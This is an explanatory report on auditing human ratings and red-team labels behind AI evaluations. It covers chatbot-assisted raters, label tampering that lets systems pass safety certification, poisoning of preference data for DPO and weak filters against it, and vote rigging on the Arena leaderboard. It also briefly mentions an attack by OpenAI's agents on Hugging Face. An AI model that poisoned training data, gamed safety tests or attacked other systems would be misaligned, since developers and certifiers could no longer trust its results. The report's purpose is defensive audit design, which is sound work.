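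Rates of apparent AI use also differ greatly between platforms. Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about privacy in July and August 2025 and looked for AI-written answers, mainly by checking for copying and pasting. They found signs of AI use in fewer than 10% of responses on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk, but could not confirm which answers a model had written. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that nine of 155 researchers surveyed about crowdsourcing admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the questionnaire.

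An average rate of chatbot use doesn't show how that use is distributed among raters, which is what a client most needs to know. A 1% rate among 20 equally busy raters could mean that everyone uses a chatbot for one task in a hundred, or that 19 never use one and the other uses it for a fifth of their tasks. Sehgal and colleagues report results that suggest the second pattern is closer to the truth, and they recommend combining signs of poor quality across all of a worker's studies.

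### What a pasted judgement leaves behind

A number from 1 to 5 has no writing style, so detectors can't identify ratings chosen by a chatbot. Comments contain more evidence, but Xu and Malkin note that detectors have proved unreliable even on longer texts. They also cite research in which human readers did only slightly better than chance.

The rater's behavior during the task may give the platform better evidence. Someone who consults an outside chatbot often copies both answers, leaves the tab, then returns and enters a choice. Xu and Malkin found copying and pasting to be a relatively reliable sign in their surveys. But an honest rater may do the same to check a date in a search engine, and a dishonest one can avoid leaving these signs by using the chatbot on a phone.

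Banning the behaviour helps less than one might hope. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, data quality fell. On Prolific, they only asked 50 participants not to use AI, and detected none who did. With so few people, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

An auditor could also run the chatbots that raters are likely to use on the same outputs and see whose ratings match unusually well. This works best on raters who use a chatbot for all their work. If honest raters agree with a chatbot on 68% of preference pairs, a rater who copies its answers for a fifth of the pairs and judges the rest honestly will agree on about 74%. Over 100 pairs, an honest rater's figure typically varies by about 5 points by chance, so this rater would hardly stand out. Honest raters can also have high agreement with a chatbot, because developers train chatbots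 to predict what people prefer.

### Hidden questions with known answers

A client can mix tasks whose correct answers it already knows into the rest and check how each rater does on them. For instance, the client might plant a wrong date in one answer of a preference pair. The rater shouldn't be able to tell these tasks from the others.

Suppose each rater answers ten hidden test questions with two options each and must get at least eight right. Someone who clicks at random will pass about 5% of the time. Honest raters who get each question right 90% of the time will fail about 7% of the time, so a project with 200 of them would wrongly flag about 14. More questions reduce both errors but take up paid time. The client should also check the answer key, because an honest rater may fail a question whose official answer is wrong or a matter of taste.

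Keeping the hidden questions secret matters as much as how many there are. In *All That Glitters Is Gold*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) showed how workers could identify these questions by comparing what they were given, because projects tend to reuse hidden questions more often than ordinary ones. A vendor's coordinator who has the answers can also give an invented rater a perfect record. The client should therefore write the questions, keep the answers to itself and replace the questions regularly.

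Ordinary attention checks don't catch raters who use chatbots, because language models pass them easily. Hidden questions that people get right and chatbots get wrong work better. If five of ten hidden questions are like this, a rater who pastes everything into a chatbot will score about five. These questions may stop working when the chatbot improves, and different raters may use different chatbots, so the client has to keep testing the questions.

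Known answers are valuable because they come from outside the group of raters. The methods below need no answer key, so they are cheaper and can use every rating, but their standard of truth comes from the raters themselves.

### The Dawid–Skene model

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a model for combining several anaesthetists' assessments of the same patients when the right answers are unknown. The model gives each rater a table of how often they choose each label for each true answer. For red-team labels, the table might show that a rater marks 90% of successful attacks and 20% of failed attacks as successes. Someone who clicks at random would mark both kinds of attack as successes at the same rate.

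The tables and the true labels are both unknown, so the model estimates them together:

1. Start with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with that guess to fill in the rater's table.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each possible true label.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

For an output *i*, the probability that the true label is *t* is proportional to

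*p*(*t*) × ∏ⱼ *π*ⱼ(*t*, *ℓ*ᵢⱼ),

where *p*(*t*) is how common label *t* is overall, *ℓ*ᵢⱼ is the label that rater *j* gave, and *π*ⱼ(*t*, *ℓ*ᵢⱼ) is the entry in that rater's table for giving it when the truth is *t*. Suppose successes and failures are equally common. A rater who is right 90% of the time reports a success, and two who are right 60% of the time report failures. The odds in favour of success are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6), or 4 to 1, so the model sides with the one good rater against the majority.

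Multiplying the entries is valid only if raters make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. Raters who copy from the same chatbot violate that assumption. Suppose five people label every output. Two are honest and right 85% of the time, and three paste in the same verdict from a chatbot that is right 75% of the time. The three always form a majority, so the first estimate of the true labels is the chatbot's list of labels. The model then estimates that the chatbot users are 100% reliable. The honest raters agree with the chatbot 67.5% of the time (0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25), so the model uses that figure as their reliability. Further rounds don't change these estimates, and a project that dropped the raters it estimated to be least reliable would drop the two honest ones.

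The honest raters would score about 85% and the chatbot users about 75% on hidden questions as hard as the rest of the work. Those scores rank the two groups correctly, but it takes many questions to be sure of a ten-point gap.

An auditor can put known answers into the Dawid–Skene model by fixing those labels at the start. This helps if there are enough known answers, but a handful among thousands of ordinary outputs may have little effect on the tables. Checking raters' scores on the known answers separately is safer.

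### Paying raters for informative agreement

*Peer prediction* pays raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers, so that honest effort should earn the most. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced the idea. Paying for agreement alone would let everyone earn the maximum by always answering "safe." *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) therefore subtracts how often two raters' answers match on different tasks, where any match is a coincidence.

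The table shows what pairs of raters would earn on average if half the outputs were harmful, half were safe, and the accuracy figures were the same as in the previous example. The payment for perfect agreement is one point.

| Pair | Agreement on the same output | Agreement on different outputs | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest raters | 74.5% | 50% | 0.245 |
| Two who click at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
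| Two who always answer "safe" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Two who use the same chatbot | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

The formula handles the second and third pairs well, but it pays the chatbot users twice as much as the honest raters because it can't distinguish agreement about the output from agreement that comes from using the same software.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, try to fix this by taking account of labels that the client has obtained from a language model. A simplified version shows why that can work. Among the outputs that the chatbot calls harmful, its two users label every output harmful, so they agree as often on different outputs as on the same one, and their payment falls to zero. The honest raters still agree 74.5% of the time on the same output, but only about 56% of the time on different outputs in this group.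 This leaves them a payment of about 0.18, because their answers contain information that the chatbot's label does not.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their scoring method works under certain conditions and report that it detected low-effort cheating robustly in real crowdsourcing datasets. It is designed for multiple-choice labels, where text detectors are useless, so it suits AI ratings better than most of the alternatives. But the client has to guess which model the raters are using, or one that gives similar answers. An honest rater whose judgements match the chatbot's will also score badly. This may be acceptable if the client is deciding whose ratings add information, but a low score is a poor reason to accuse somebody of cheating.

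Raters might also share a source other than a chatbot, such as a list of answers they pass around or a coordinator's instruction about which model should win. The client would have no copy of that source to compare with their ratings, and both Dawid–Skene and ordinary peer prediction would score the raters who followed it highly. Hidden questions could still expose them, as long as whoever wrote the list did not know the answers.

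## Red-team labels and certification results

The Dawid–Skene model and peer prediction work best with many ratings and a fair mix of answers. Red-team tests often produce neither. Most labels are either "harmful", if the attack worked, or "safe", if it failed, and nearly all of these are "safe". To pass, the developer must also keep the rate of successful attacks within a set limit.

Suppose a contract requires that fewer than 1% of red-team attempts succeed. If 14 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the system fails at 1.4%. If somebody relabels five of those 14 as safe, it passes at 0.9%. That requires changing one label in 200, whereas the manager in the earlier example had to change one score in 33, raising six 2s to 5s in a batch of 200. A random check of 100 attempts would miss all five changed labels about 59% of the time.

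The rate can also fall without any relabelling. Deleting five successes leaves 9 successes in 995 attempts, which passes. Adding 401 weak attacks that all fail gives 14 in 1,401, which is just under 1%. An auditor should therefore check the attempts counted in the rate against those the red team planned and those it made.

Luck matters a lot with such small numbers. A system with a true rate of 1.4% would pass this test about 11% of the time, and one at exactly 1% would pass about 46% of the time. Results from many tests might cluster just under the limit, as averages can cluster just above a pass mark, but a certifier may have only one or two tests of any system, too few to show such a pattern.

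A single label matters even more when successful attacks are rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a company's research lab, calculates that if attacks truly succeed 1% of the time, 299 attempts in a row will all fail slightly less than 5% of the time. An unbroken run of 299 failures is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% by the same standard requires about 3,000 attempts without a success.

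Kaur also compares two possible success rates, 0.1% and 0.05%, using a test of 520 attempts. One success multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 1.54, and no successes multiplies them by 0.77, so relabelling that one success as safe halves the odds. The calculation treats attempts as independent, but many red-team attempts are variations on the same trick, so a test with no successes may be weaker evidence than it appears.

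### Checking overturned labels

Suppose the first set of labels shows 20 successes in 1,000 attempts. Reviewers then change 13 labels, 12 from "harmful" to "safe" and one from "safe" to "harmful", which leaves nine successes, few enough to pass. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 12 of the 13 going towards "safe" would be 14/8,192, or about 0.002. This low probability does not by itself show tampering, because honest changes are often more likely to go one way than the other.

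The simplest reason is that reviewers may have looked only at the "harmful" labels. Every change would then have to be towards "safe", and the auditor could learn nothing from a split of 13 to 0. In the example, somebody changed a "safe" label, so they must have looked at one or more of those, but perhaps not many. The auditor needs a list of every label the reviewers examined, including the ones they left unchanged.

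The changes can be lopsided even if the reviewers check everything. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 attacks really worked, and the raters wrongly mark 10% of the successes as safe and 1% of the failures as harmful. A perfect reviewer would then change about ten labels to "safe" and one to "harmful". At that ratio, a set of 13 changes would include at least 12 to "safe" about two thirds of the time. Red-teamers who earn a bonus for each success may also claim doubtful ones, which an honest reviewer would overturn.

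Data from *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) show how lopsided honest corrections could be. The researchers ran an automated attack on two older open models and collected 1,040 answers to harmful requests. One researcher labelled every answer, and the team compared those labels with the verdicts of eight automated evaluators. The table shows the changes that would make the verdicts of four of the evaluators match the human labels.

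| Evaluator | "Harmful" to "safe" | "Safe" to "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 27 | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20 | 3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 21 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 45 | 35 |

Under the 50:50 assumption, a split at least as lopsided towards "safe" as the one for Llama Guard 3 would have a probability of about 0.0002, even though nobody had altered anything. The corrections to the HarmBench classifier mostly go the other way. Some of the errors were plain mistakes. For example, OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 answers from one model that the human annotator did not count, and 32 of them appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The first labels came from software and the corrections from one person, so the ratios may not apply to human raters. But human raters can also lean one way, so an auditor should estimate their error rates before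 choosing a null hypothesis.

A better test is to have new reviewers judge the changed cases again. They should use the rating guide that was in force at the time, without seeing the earlier labels or knowing which result would help the developer. The auditor should mix in some unchanged cases, both "harmful" and "safe", because reviewers who know every case is disputed may look for reasons to reverse the labels. The unchanged cases also show how the new reviewers judge cases whose labels nobody questioned.

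Suppose the auditor mixes the 13 changed cases with the eight "harmful" labels that the first reviewers left unchanged and 40 "safe" ones. The new reviewers call seven of the eight harmful, and two of the 40. If they call only one of the 12 cases changed to "safe" harmful, the first reviewers were probably right to change them. If they call nine of the 12 harmful, those nine look much more like the successes the first reviewers upheld. Restoring them would bring the total to 18, and the system would fail.

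This second result would still not prove dishonesty. If all 12 cases were so close that new reviewers were equally likely to choose either label, they would call at least nine of them harmful about 7% of the time. The first reviewers may also have been lenient in general. An innocent explanation would be less plausible if they had stopped as soon as the number of successes fell to nine, or had upheld similar cases in a test that the system was passing comfortably.

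### How far people agree that an attack worked

New reviewers can settle a dispute only if people broadly agree on what counts as a successful attack. Researchers often measure this agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Recent papers report fairly high agreement.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes a dataset in which three annotators sorted 400 answers into failed, partial and successful attacks. Their agreement was 0.823 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that here counts a disagreement between "failed" and "partial" as smaller than one between "failed" and "successful". *JailMeter* (2026) also reports high agreement, on 100 cases, and concludes that its definition of success is objective. This goes too far, because agreement shows only that the annotators applied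 the guide in the same way, and other people might still reject the definition.

When successes are rare, raters can agree on nearly all labels and still dispute enough of them to change a test's result. The table gives two examples in which two raters each mark 14 of 1,000 attempts as successes.

| Successes that both raters mark | Labels in dispute | Raw agreement | Kappa | Rate if both must agree | Rate if one is enough |
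|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6 | 99.4% | 0.78 | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 12 | 98.8% | 0.57 | 0.8% | 2.0% |

In the first example, the system fails a 1% limit under either rule for combining the two raters' labels. In the second, whether it passes depends on the rule, although the raters agree on 98.8% of attempts. A developer should report how many of the successes are in dispute, because raw agreement mostly reflects the large number of obvious failures. A kappa from a test with many successes may not apply to a test with few, since the mix of easy and difficult cases can differ.

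In the study by Wan and colleagues, all eight evaluators gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 answers that the human annotator called successes.

Some of these disagreements were about what counts as harm. Asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged the story as violent, while two others treated it as a parody that didn't fulfill the request, a disagreement that two honest people could also have.

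Written guides can also conflict. Under Wan and colleagues' guide, instructions for a weapon count as a success even if they would not work, but fake news counts only if it could plausibly cause harm. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that useful help with a harmful activity may require correct and actionable information. A chemist using that definition could overturn a "harmful" label because the recipe was useless, and a reviewer using Wan and colleagues' guide would restore it.

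Labels also depend on what the reviewer knows. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator with programming experience can judge whether code would work, but may accept a fabricated claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. If experts overturn labels from non-experts, the new reviewers in a blind test should have expertise similar to that of the experts. Otherwise they may repeat the non-experts' mistakes, and honest corrections will look like tampering.

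### Passing a certification without changing a label

A developer that fails a certification test can take it again, much as a vendor can rate a batch again until it passes. For the system with a true success rate of 1.4%, taking three tests would raise the chance of passing at least once from about 11% to about 29%, unless the certifier pooled the results. Retesting is reasonable if the developer has changed the system since the last test, but the new test should include attacks the developer has not seen, because a system can learn to refuse the 14 attacks that worked while remaining open to similar ones. A certifier who receives only the passing result needs a list of every test the developer started.

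The developer may also be able to choose the assessor. On identical answers, Wan and colleagues' eight evaluators gave success rates for a single model ranging from 1.9% to 7.7%. The human labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. One evaluator found the older model more vulnerable and another found the newer one more vulnerable, but only the second difference was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Human assessors may also differ in strictness, so a developer that asks several for a pilot assessment could hire the most lenient without asking anybody to be dishonest. The certifier should therefore ask who else assessed the system and what they found.

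Changing the scoring guide can have a large effect without leaving any edited labels. One of the evaluators in a study by Wan and colleagues scored answers from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more as successes, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s. A developer with a limit of 3% would fail under the first cutoff and pass under the second. Another evaluator scored answers from 0 to 10, and its success rate hardly changed with the cutoff because most of its scores were near 0 or 10. An auditor can measure the effect by applying the old and new guides to the same answers, then ask whether the developer proposed the change before or after seeing the result.

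*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends stating whether a success rate is the share of answers that succeeded or the share of requests for which at least one of several attempts succeeded. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success and an attacker tries every request ten times, about 1% of answers but 9.6% of requests will count as successes. The choice should depend on how attackers would behave. The per-request rate may be more relevant if they can retry freely, since they need only one success.

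The success rate also depends on how the developer averages categories. Suppose the 1,000 attempts include 900 about ordinary crime, with five successes, and 100 about weapons, with nine. The overall rate is 1.4%, but it rises to 4.8% if the developer gives the two categories equal weight. Either method can be reasonable, but the developer should choose one before anybody sees the labels.

There can also be good reasons to remove requests from a test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises a study that reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities, arguing that the requests did not properly represent behaviour the company's policy was meant to prevent. An attack that gets an answer to a harmless question has not achieved much, so removing the question makes the test more accurate. But a developer who looks for harmless questions only among the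 successful attacks is adjusting the result, just as a vendor does by seeking second opinions only on low scores.

It is also a problem when developers pay for their own assessments, because an assessor may hope to be hired again even if the fee is the same for a pass and a fail. Assessors can also depend on developers for access and computing. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that the work used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. This does not show that METR's findings were biased, but few independent groups could easily pay that much themselves.

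### What the rules require people to keep

Independence rules reduce some of these incentives, but an auditor also needs to see the individual labels. The recent American laws cover independence in more detail than access to labels.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires annual independent audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, including by publishing and following its own safety framework. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The comparable laws in California and New York do not require an independent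 audit, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The auditor in Illinois must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. This could include red-team labels if the developer relied on them to follow its framework. But the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and retention. An auditor could then inspect the labels but have no copy to compare with a later version. In the dispute over Gino's data, Harvard's expert used copies of her laptop from two dates to argue that somebody had replaced a file.

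The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years, but the audit provisions do not require anyone to keep individual ratings that long. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that knowingly published a rate based on altered labels might break this rule, but only if the rate concerned a risk that the law covers.

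California has stronger rules about auditors' own records. AB 1405 requires people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law to register from 2029. According to the text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* page (2026), they must keep the documentation needed to show the basis of their results for at least ten years. That documentation could include individual labels, although the law does not mention them. Auditors must also report any material gaps in the evidence they received. If a developer supplies only a table of success rates, the auditor may have nothing more detailed to keep, and the reported gap would be the main warning to later readers.

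AB 1405 also prohibits auditors from assessing their own work or assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked at the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Individual auditors may not seek or negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit. Accountants and accounting firms can meet some of these requirements by following their professional standards.

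SB 813, which California's governor signed on the same day in September 2026, creates a voluntary scheme for organisations that assess AI risks. The state has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria for approving them. The text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* page (2026) allows an approved organisation to accept the market rate from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the result. The state must consider poor documentation and material misrepresentations in audit reports when deciding whether to suspend an organisation. The law does not require developers to hire these organisations. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

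The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The documentation includes test logs and dated, signed test reports. The Act does not specify whether the logs must contain every human judgement behind a reported rate.

The White House accord of September 2026 is less detailed, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as one page long. Six companies voluntarily agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement does not set a common auditor or testing method, although the companies are due to meet regularly to agree on standards. Neither summary mentions a duty to keep individual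 ratings. A buyer who wants to inspect the labels behind a certificate should therefore secure access to them in the contract before testing starts.

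## False alarms, missed tampering and proof

A buyer with access to the individual ratings can run many of the tests described so far on every batch it receives. Most of those batches are probably genuine, so even a good test may flag more genuine batches than altered ones.

Suppose a client screens 500 batches of ratings, and somebody has altered five of them (1%). The test catches 80% of altered batches and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. On average, it flags four of the five altered batches and about 25 of the 495 honest ones. Only about 14% of its flags are right, so an auditor shouldn't treat a flag alone as proof of tampering.

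### How much a flag should change an auditor's mind

Before the test, the odds that a given batch is altered are 5 to 495, or 1 to 99. An altered batch is 16 times as likely as an honest one to be flagged (0.80/0.05), so a flag multiplies the odds by 16, giving 16 to 99. With the same test, and so the same multiplier, the odds after a flag still vary with how common alteration is, as the table shows.

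| Share of batches altered | Flags that are right, one test | Flags that are right, two independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 20% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% |

Nobody knows which row applies to AI ratings, because there are no confirmed cases. An auditor can still raise the share of flags that are correct by screening the batches where people have most reason to cheat. If all five altered batches were among 60 that narrowly passed, screening only those 60 would produce four correct flags and about three false ones. This works only if a high average doesn't itself trigger the test, because honest batches that narrowly passed may have high averages by luck.

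The imaginary test is also better than some real ones. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* reports that its method rated a randomly chosen cheater, who had copied GPT-3.5, as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest rater 78% to 89% of the time, depending on the task. If both groups' suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of honest raters would catch only about 29% to 54% of the cheaters.

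### Why two tests on one file are rarely independent

Running a second independent test with the same error rates on the flagged batches raises the share of correct flags from 14% to about 72%. On average, the second test flags 3.2 of the four altered batches again, but only about 1.2 of the 25 honest ones. However, the client now misses nearly two of the five altered batches instead of one.

Two tests are independent in this sense if an honest batch that fails one is no more likely than other honest batches to fail the other. Tests on the same file rarely meet this condition. An honest batch that happens to contain few 1s and 2s will have a high average, a low variance and unusual counts, so it can fail three tests for one innocent reason. Easy prompts or a generous rater can have the same effect.

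Suppose half of the 25 honest batches that failed the first test also fail the second. Even if the second test flags all four altered batches, only about a quarter of the batches that fail both tests were altered. An auditor who assumed the two tests were independent would think the figure was over 70%.

A second check is more likely to be independent of the first if it uses evidence from a different source. After testing the scores, an auditor could check the edit log or ask people to read the raters' comments without seeing the scores. Even then, both checks can raise a false alarm for the same reason. For example, a display fault can reverse raters' choices and also make their comments contradict those choices. The auditor can measure this overlap by running both checks on batches from a trusted source and counting how often both flag the same batch.

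### Correcting for many tests

An auditor who runs 15 independent tests on a batch of genuine ratings, each at the 5% significance level, has a 54% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used it when comparing the behaviour of 15 language models, and accepted a difference only if its p-value was below 0.05/15, or 0.0033.

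The correction works even when the tests overlap, but it makes real tampering harder to detect. For 500 batches, the significance level would fall to 0.0001. If the test statistic follows a bell curve, the test that caught 80% of altered batches would then catch about 11%, and would more likely than not miss all five altered batches.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false flags among all flags, instead of the chance of even one. The auditor chooses an acceptable share, such as 10%, and sorts the 500 p-values from smallest to largest. They compare the smallest with 0.10 × 1/500, the next with 0.10 × 2/500, and so on. They then find the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, and flag that batch and every batch before it. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, and also under some kinds of overlap.

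How strict the rule should be depends on what the client will do after a flag. If the client will only request the raw record for each flagged batch, 25 false alarms may be acceptable, and a strict correction would cause it to miss tampering for little benefit. If the client will withhold payment or remove a rater, it needs a much stricter rule or better evidence.

### Tests chosen after seeing the data

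Corrections for multiple testing assume that the tests can be counted, which is impossible for an auditor who browses a file until something looks strange. Suppose an auditor notices that a rater gave nothing but 5s on Thursday afternoons, and calculates that an honest rater would do this 1% of the time. The auditor would have been just as suspicious of nothing but 5s on Monday mornings, or on questions about medicine. If 20 such patterns each have an independent 1% chance, an honest rater will show at least one about 18% of the time, so the 1% figure, though correct for the Thursday pattern, overstates the evidence against the rater.

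The pattern can still be a useful lead. The auditor can write it down as a prediction and test it on weeks they haven't examined, where the 1% figure is valid. If they have many batches, they can set half aside at the start, look for patterns in the rest, and test those patterns on the half they set aside. A client with only one batch can't do this, but it can have new people re-rate the suspicious outputs or ask for the raw record.

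### Swapped choices that nobody reports

The screening in the same example misses one altered batch in five, and other evidence suggests that many changes to ratings could go unnoticed, even by the raters themselves. Most people in an experiment by Wu did not object when they were shown the wrong choice.

Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of their choices, they saw a new page with the answer they had supposedly preferred and were asked to explain why they preferred it. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants did not report 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

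Nine people who had raised no objection during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some participants noticed swaps without reporting them. The page showed only one answer, while professional platforms often keep both on screen. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so many of them may have had weak preferences. Professional raters could therefore miss fewer swaps.

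Language models classified the participants' explanations, and Wu reports that people verified the results. For the 182 unreported swaps, 69 explanations (38%) fitted the participant's real choice, 42 (23%) fitted the false one, and 71 were too vague to tell. If a platform had recorded the false choices, an auditor checking them against the written reasons could have found contradictions in at most 38% of these cases. The problem arises only when the rater writes the reason after the swap.

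A lack of complaints from raters is weak evidence that nobody changed their ratings. Asking a rater to confirm a recorded choice is also a poor check, because people may defend choices they never made. A better check is to show the rater both answers again and ask for a new choice without revealing the recorded one.

### Swapped labels that barely affect a reward model

To test whether a developer could notice bad labels from the worse performance of a reward model trained on them, Wu randomly swapped labels in a set of 160,800 preference pairs, trained reward models on them, and measured how often each model matched the labels on 8,552 unaltered pairs. The table gives results for the smaller of two model types. Its last column shows how often a standard test could distinguish a model trained on swapped labels from one trained on the original labels.

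| Training labels swapped | Loss of accuracy, percentage points | Comparisons that detected a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 64% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 100% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 100% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 100% |

Random label swaps do little harm to accuracy because they seldom reverse the overall preference. If 80% of people prefer answer A and 30% of the labels are swapped, 62% of the labels still favour A. The model becomes less confident but usually picks the same answer. In the smaller model, swapping about 16% of labels halved the average gap between the scores for preferred and rejected answers. In the larger model, it took swapping about 33% to halve the gap.

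The last column shows that a developer can detect the damage, but only by comparing the model with one trained on clean labels. A developer with such labels would have less reason to rely on the vendor's. The reward model's own scores do not reveal the damage. When Wu used the model trained on 50% swapped labels to choose the best of up to 64 answers, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, although the model's scores for them kept rising.

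Tampering is unlikely to be random, so it matters which pairs are swapped. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps did much more damage than swapping the 30% with the largest gaps. Close calls, where reversals are hardest to catch, therefore also have a large effect on the model.

### Filters for poisoned preference data

*Poisoning* means altering training data to make a model learn something its developer doesn't want. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, studied models trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They could plant a hidden harmful behaviour by altering 0.5% of the data, or about 212 of 42,537 pairs. Changing the labels but not the prompts required as much as 25%. A developer can therefore make this kind of attack much harder by protecting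 its prompts from editing.

The researchers then tried filters developed mainly for image data. They tested the first two on three sets of altered pairs, each set selected in a different way.

| What the filter looks for | Result |
|---|---|
| Labels that the trained model finds most surprising | Removing the top 10% missed most altered pairs in all three sets |
| Labels that the trained model finds least surprising | Caught 60% of altered pairs in one set but did poorly on the other two |
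| Pairs that stand out in the model's internal representation | Altered and honest pairs did not separate |
| Clusters of pairs that affect training in similar ways | The only clusters made up mostly of altered pairs held one to five pairs each |

The first filter resembles much of the software for finding mislabelled preferences, and both may fail because the model has learned from the altered pairs too. Even the 60% result would be a weak basis for accusing anyone. Altered pairs made up 5% of the data in that test, so if the filter removed 10% of all pairs, about 70% of those it removed were honest.

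Smaller attacks may also get through. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which reversing 0.3% of preference labels could manipulate a model and get past conventional defences.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, therefore don't try to identify the reversed labels. They assume that an attacker has reversed at most *K* of them, and calculate how much reversing each pair could affect training:

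*s* = *β*‖*ψ*(*x*, *y*₁) − *ψ*(*x*, *y*₂)‖.

Here *ψ* turns the prompt *x* and an answer into a list of numbers, and *β* is a setting of the training method. The result is the same whichever answer the label favours, so reversing a label can't hide the pair. The developer removes the *K* pairs with the highest *s*, or gives the most influential pairs less weight.

For a simplified class of models, Yang and colleagues prove that after *K* pairs are removed, the remaining reversed labels can shift the gradient, which guides each training step, by at most *Kδ*/(*N* − *K*). Here *N* is the original number of pairs and *δ* is the highest score left. Removing pairs also discards honest ones, which moves the model away from what it would have learned from the clean data. If nobody has tampered with the data, removing pairs has this drawback and no benefit.

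This approach may protect a model, but it doesn't show an auditor which labels are false or help a client decide whether a batch's average meets a target.

### Rigged votes on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards show how similar defences might work against people trying to evade them. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a ranking, which can influence customers and investors.

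Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that fewer than 1,000 rigged votes could move a leading model by one place if the leaderboard lacked effective defences. They worked with the Arena team on defences, including logins and limits on how often each account can vote. They also tested a check that compares each account's votes with those of ordinary users and flags differences significant at the 1% level. The check caught simple rigging but not people who imitated ordinary voters.

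Publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking helped catch vote riggers who used it to make their votes look normal, but it also misled honest readers. Huang and colleagues conclude that their defences can make rigging much more expensive but cannot fully prevent it, because someone with enough money could hire many real users.

At the 1% significance level, the check would flag about 1,000 of 100,000 honest voters. The real number could be higher, because the check treats a person's votes as independent and assumes honest people have similar tastes. Someone who asks only about poetry may reasonably prefer different models from most visitors.

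Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested three defences in simulations:

- Suspending accounts that cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the simplest rigging, even when the limit was 100 votes.
- The check on voting patterns worked against more varied rigging until the riggers made about 20% of their votes ordinary ones. Detection then fell to 20%, while the gain in rank fell by less than 15%.
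- Discarding votes that contradicted a model's past record still left gains of six or seven places for the most effective rigging, compared with about ten in the simulation without filtering.

The strictest version of the last defence throws out every vote for a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning, including honest votes for an unexpected winner, which a leaderboard should count.

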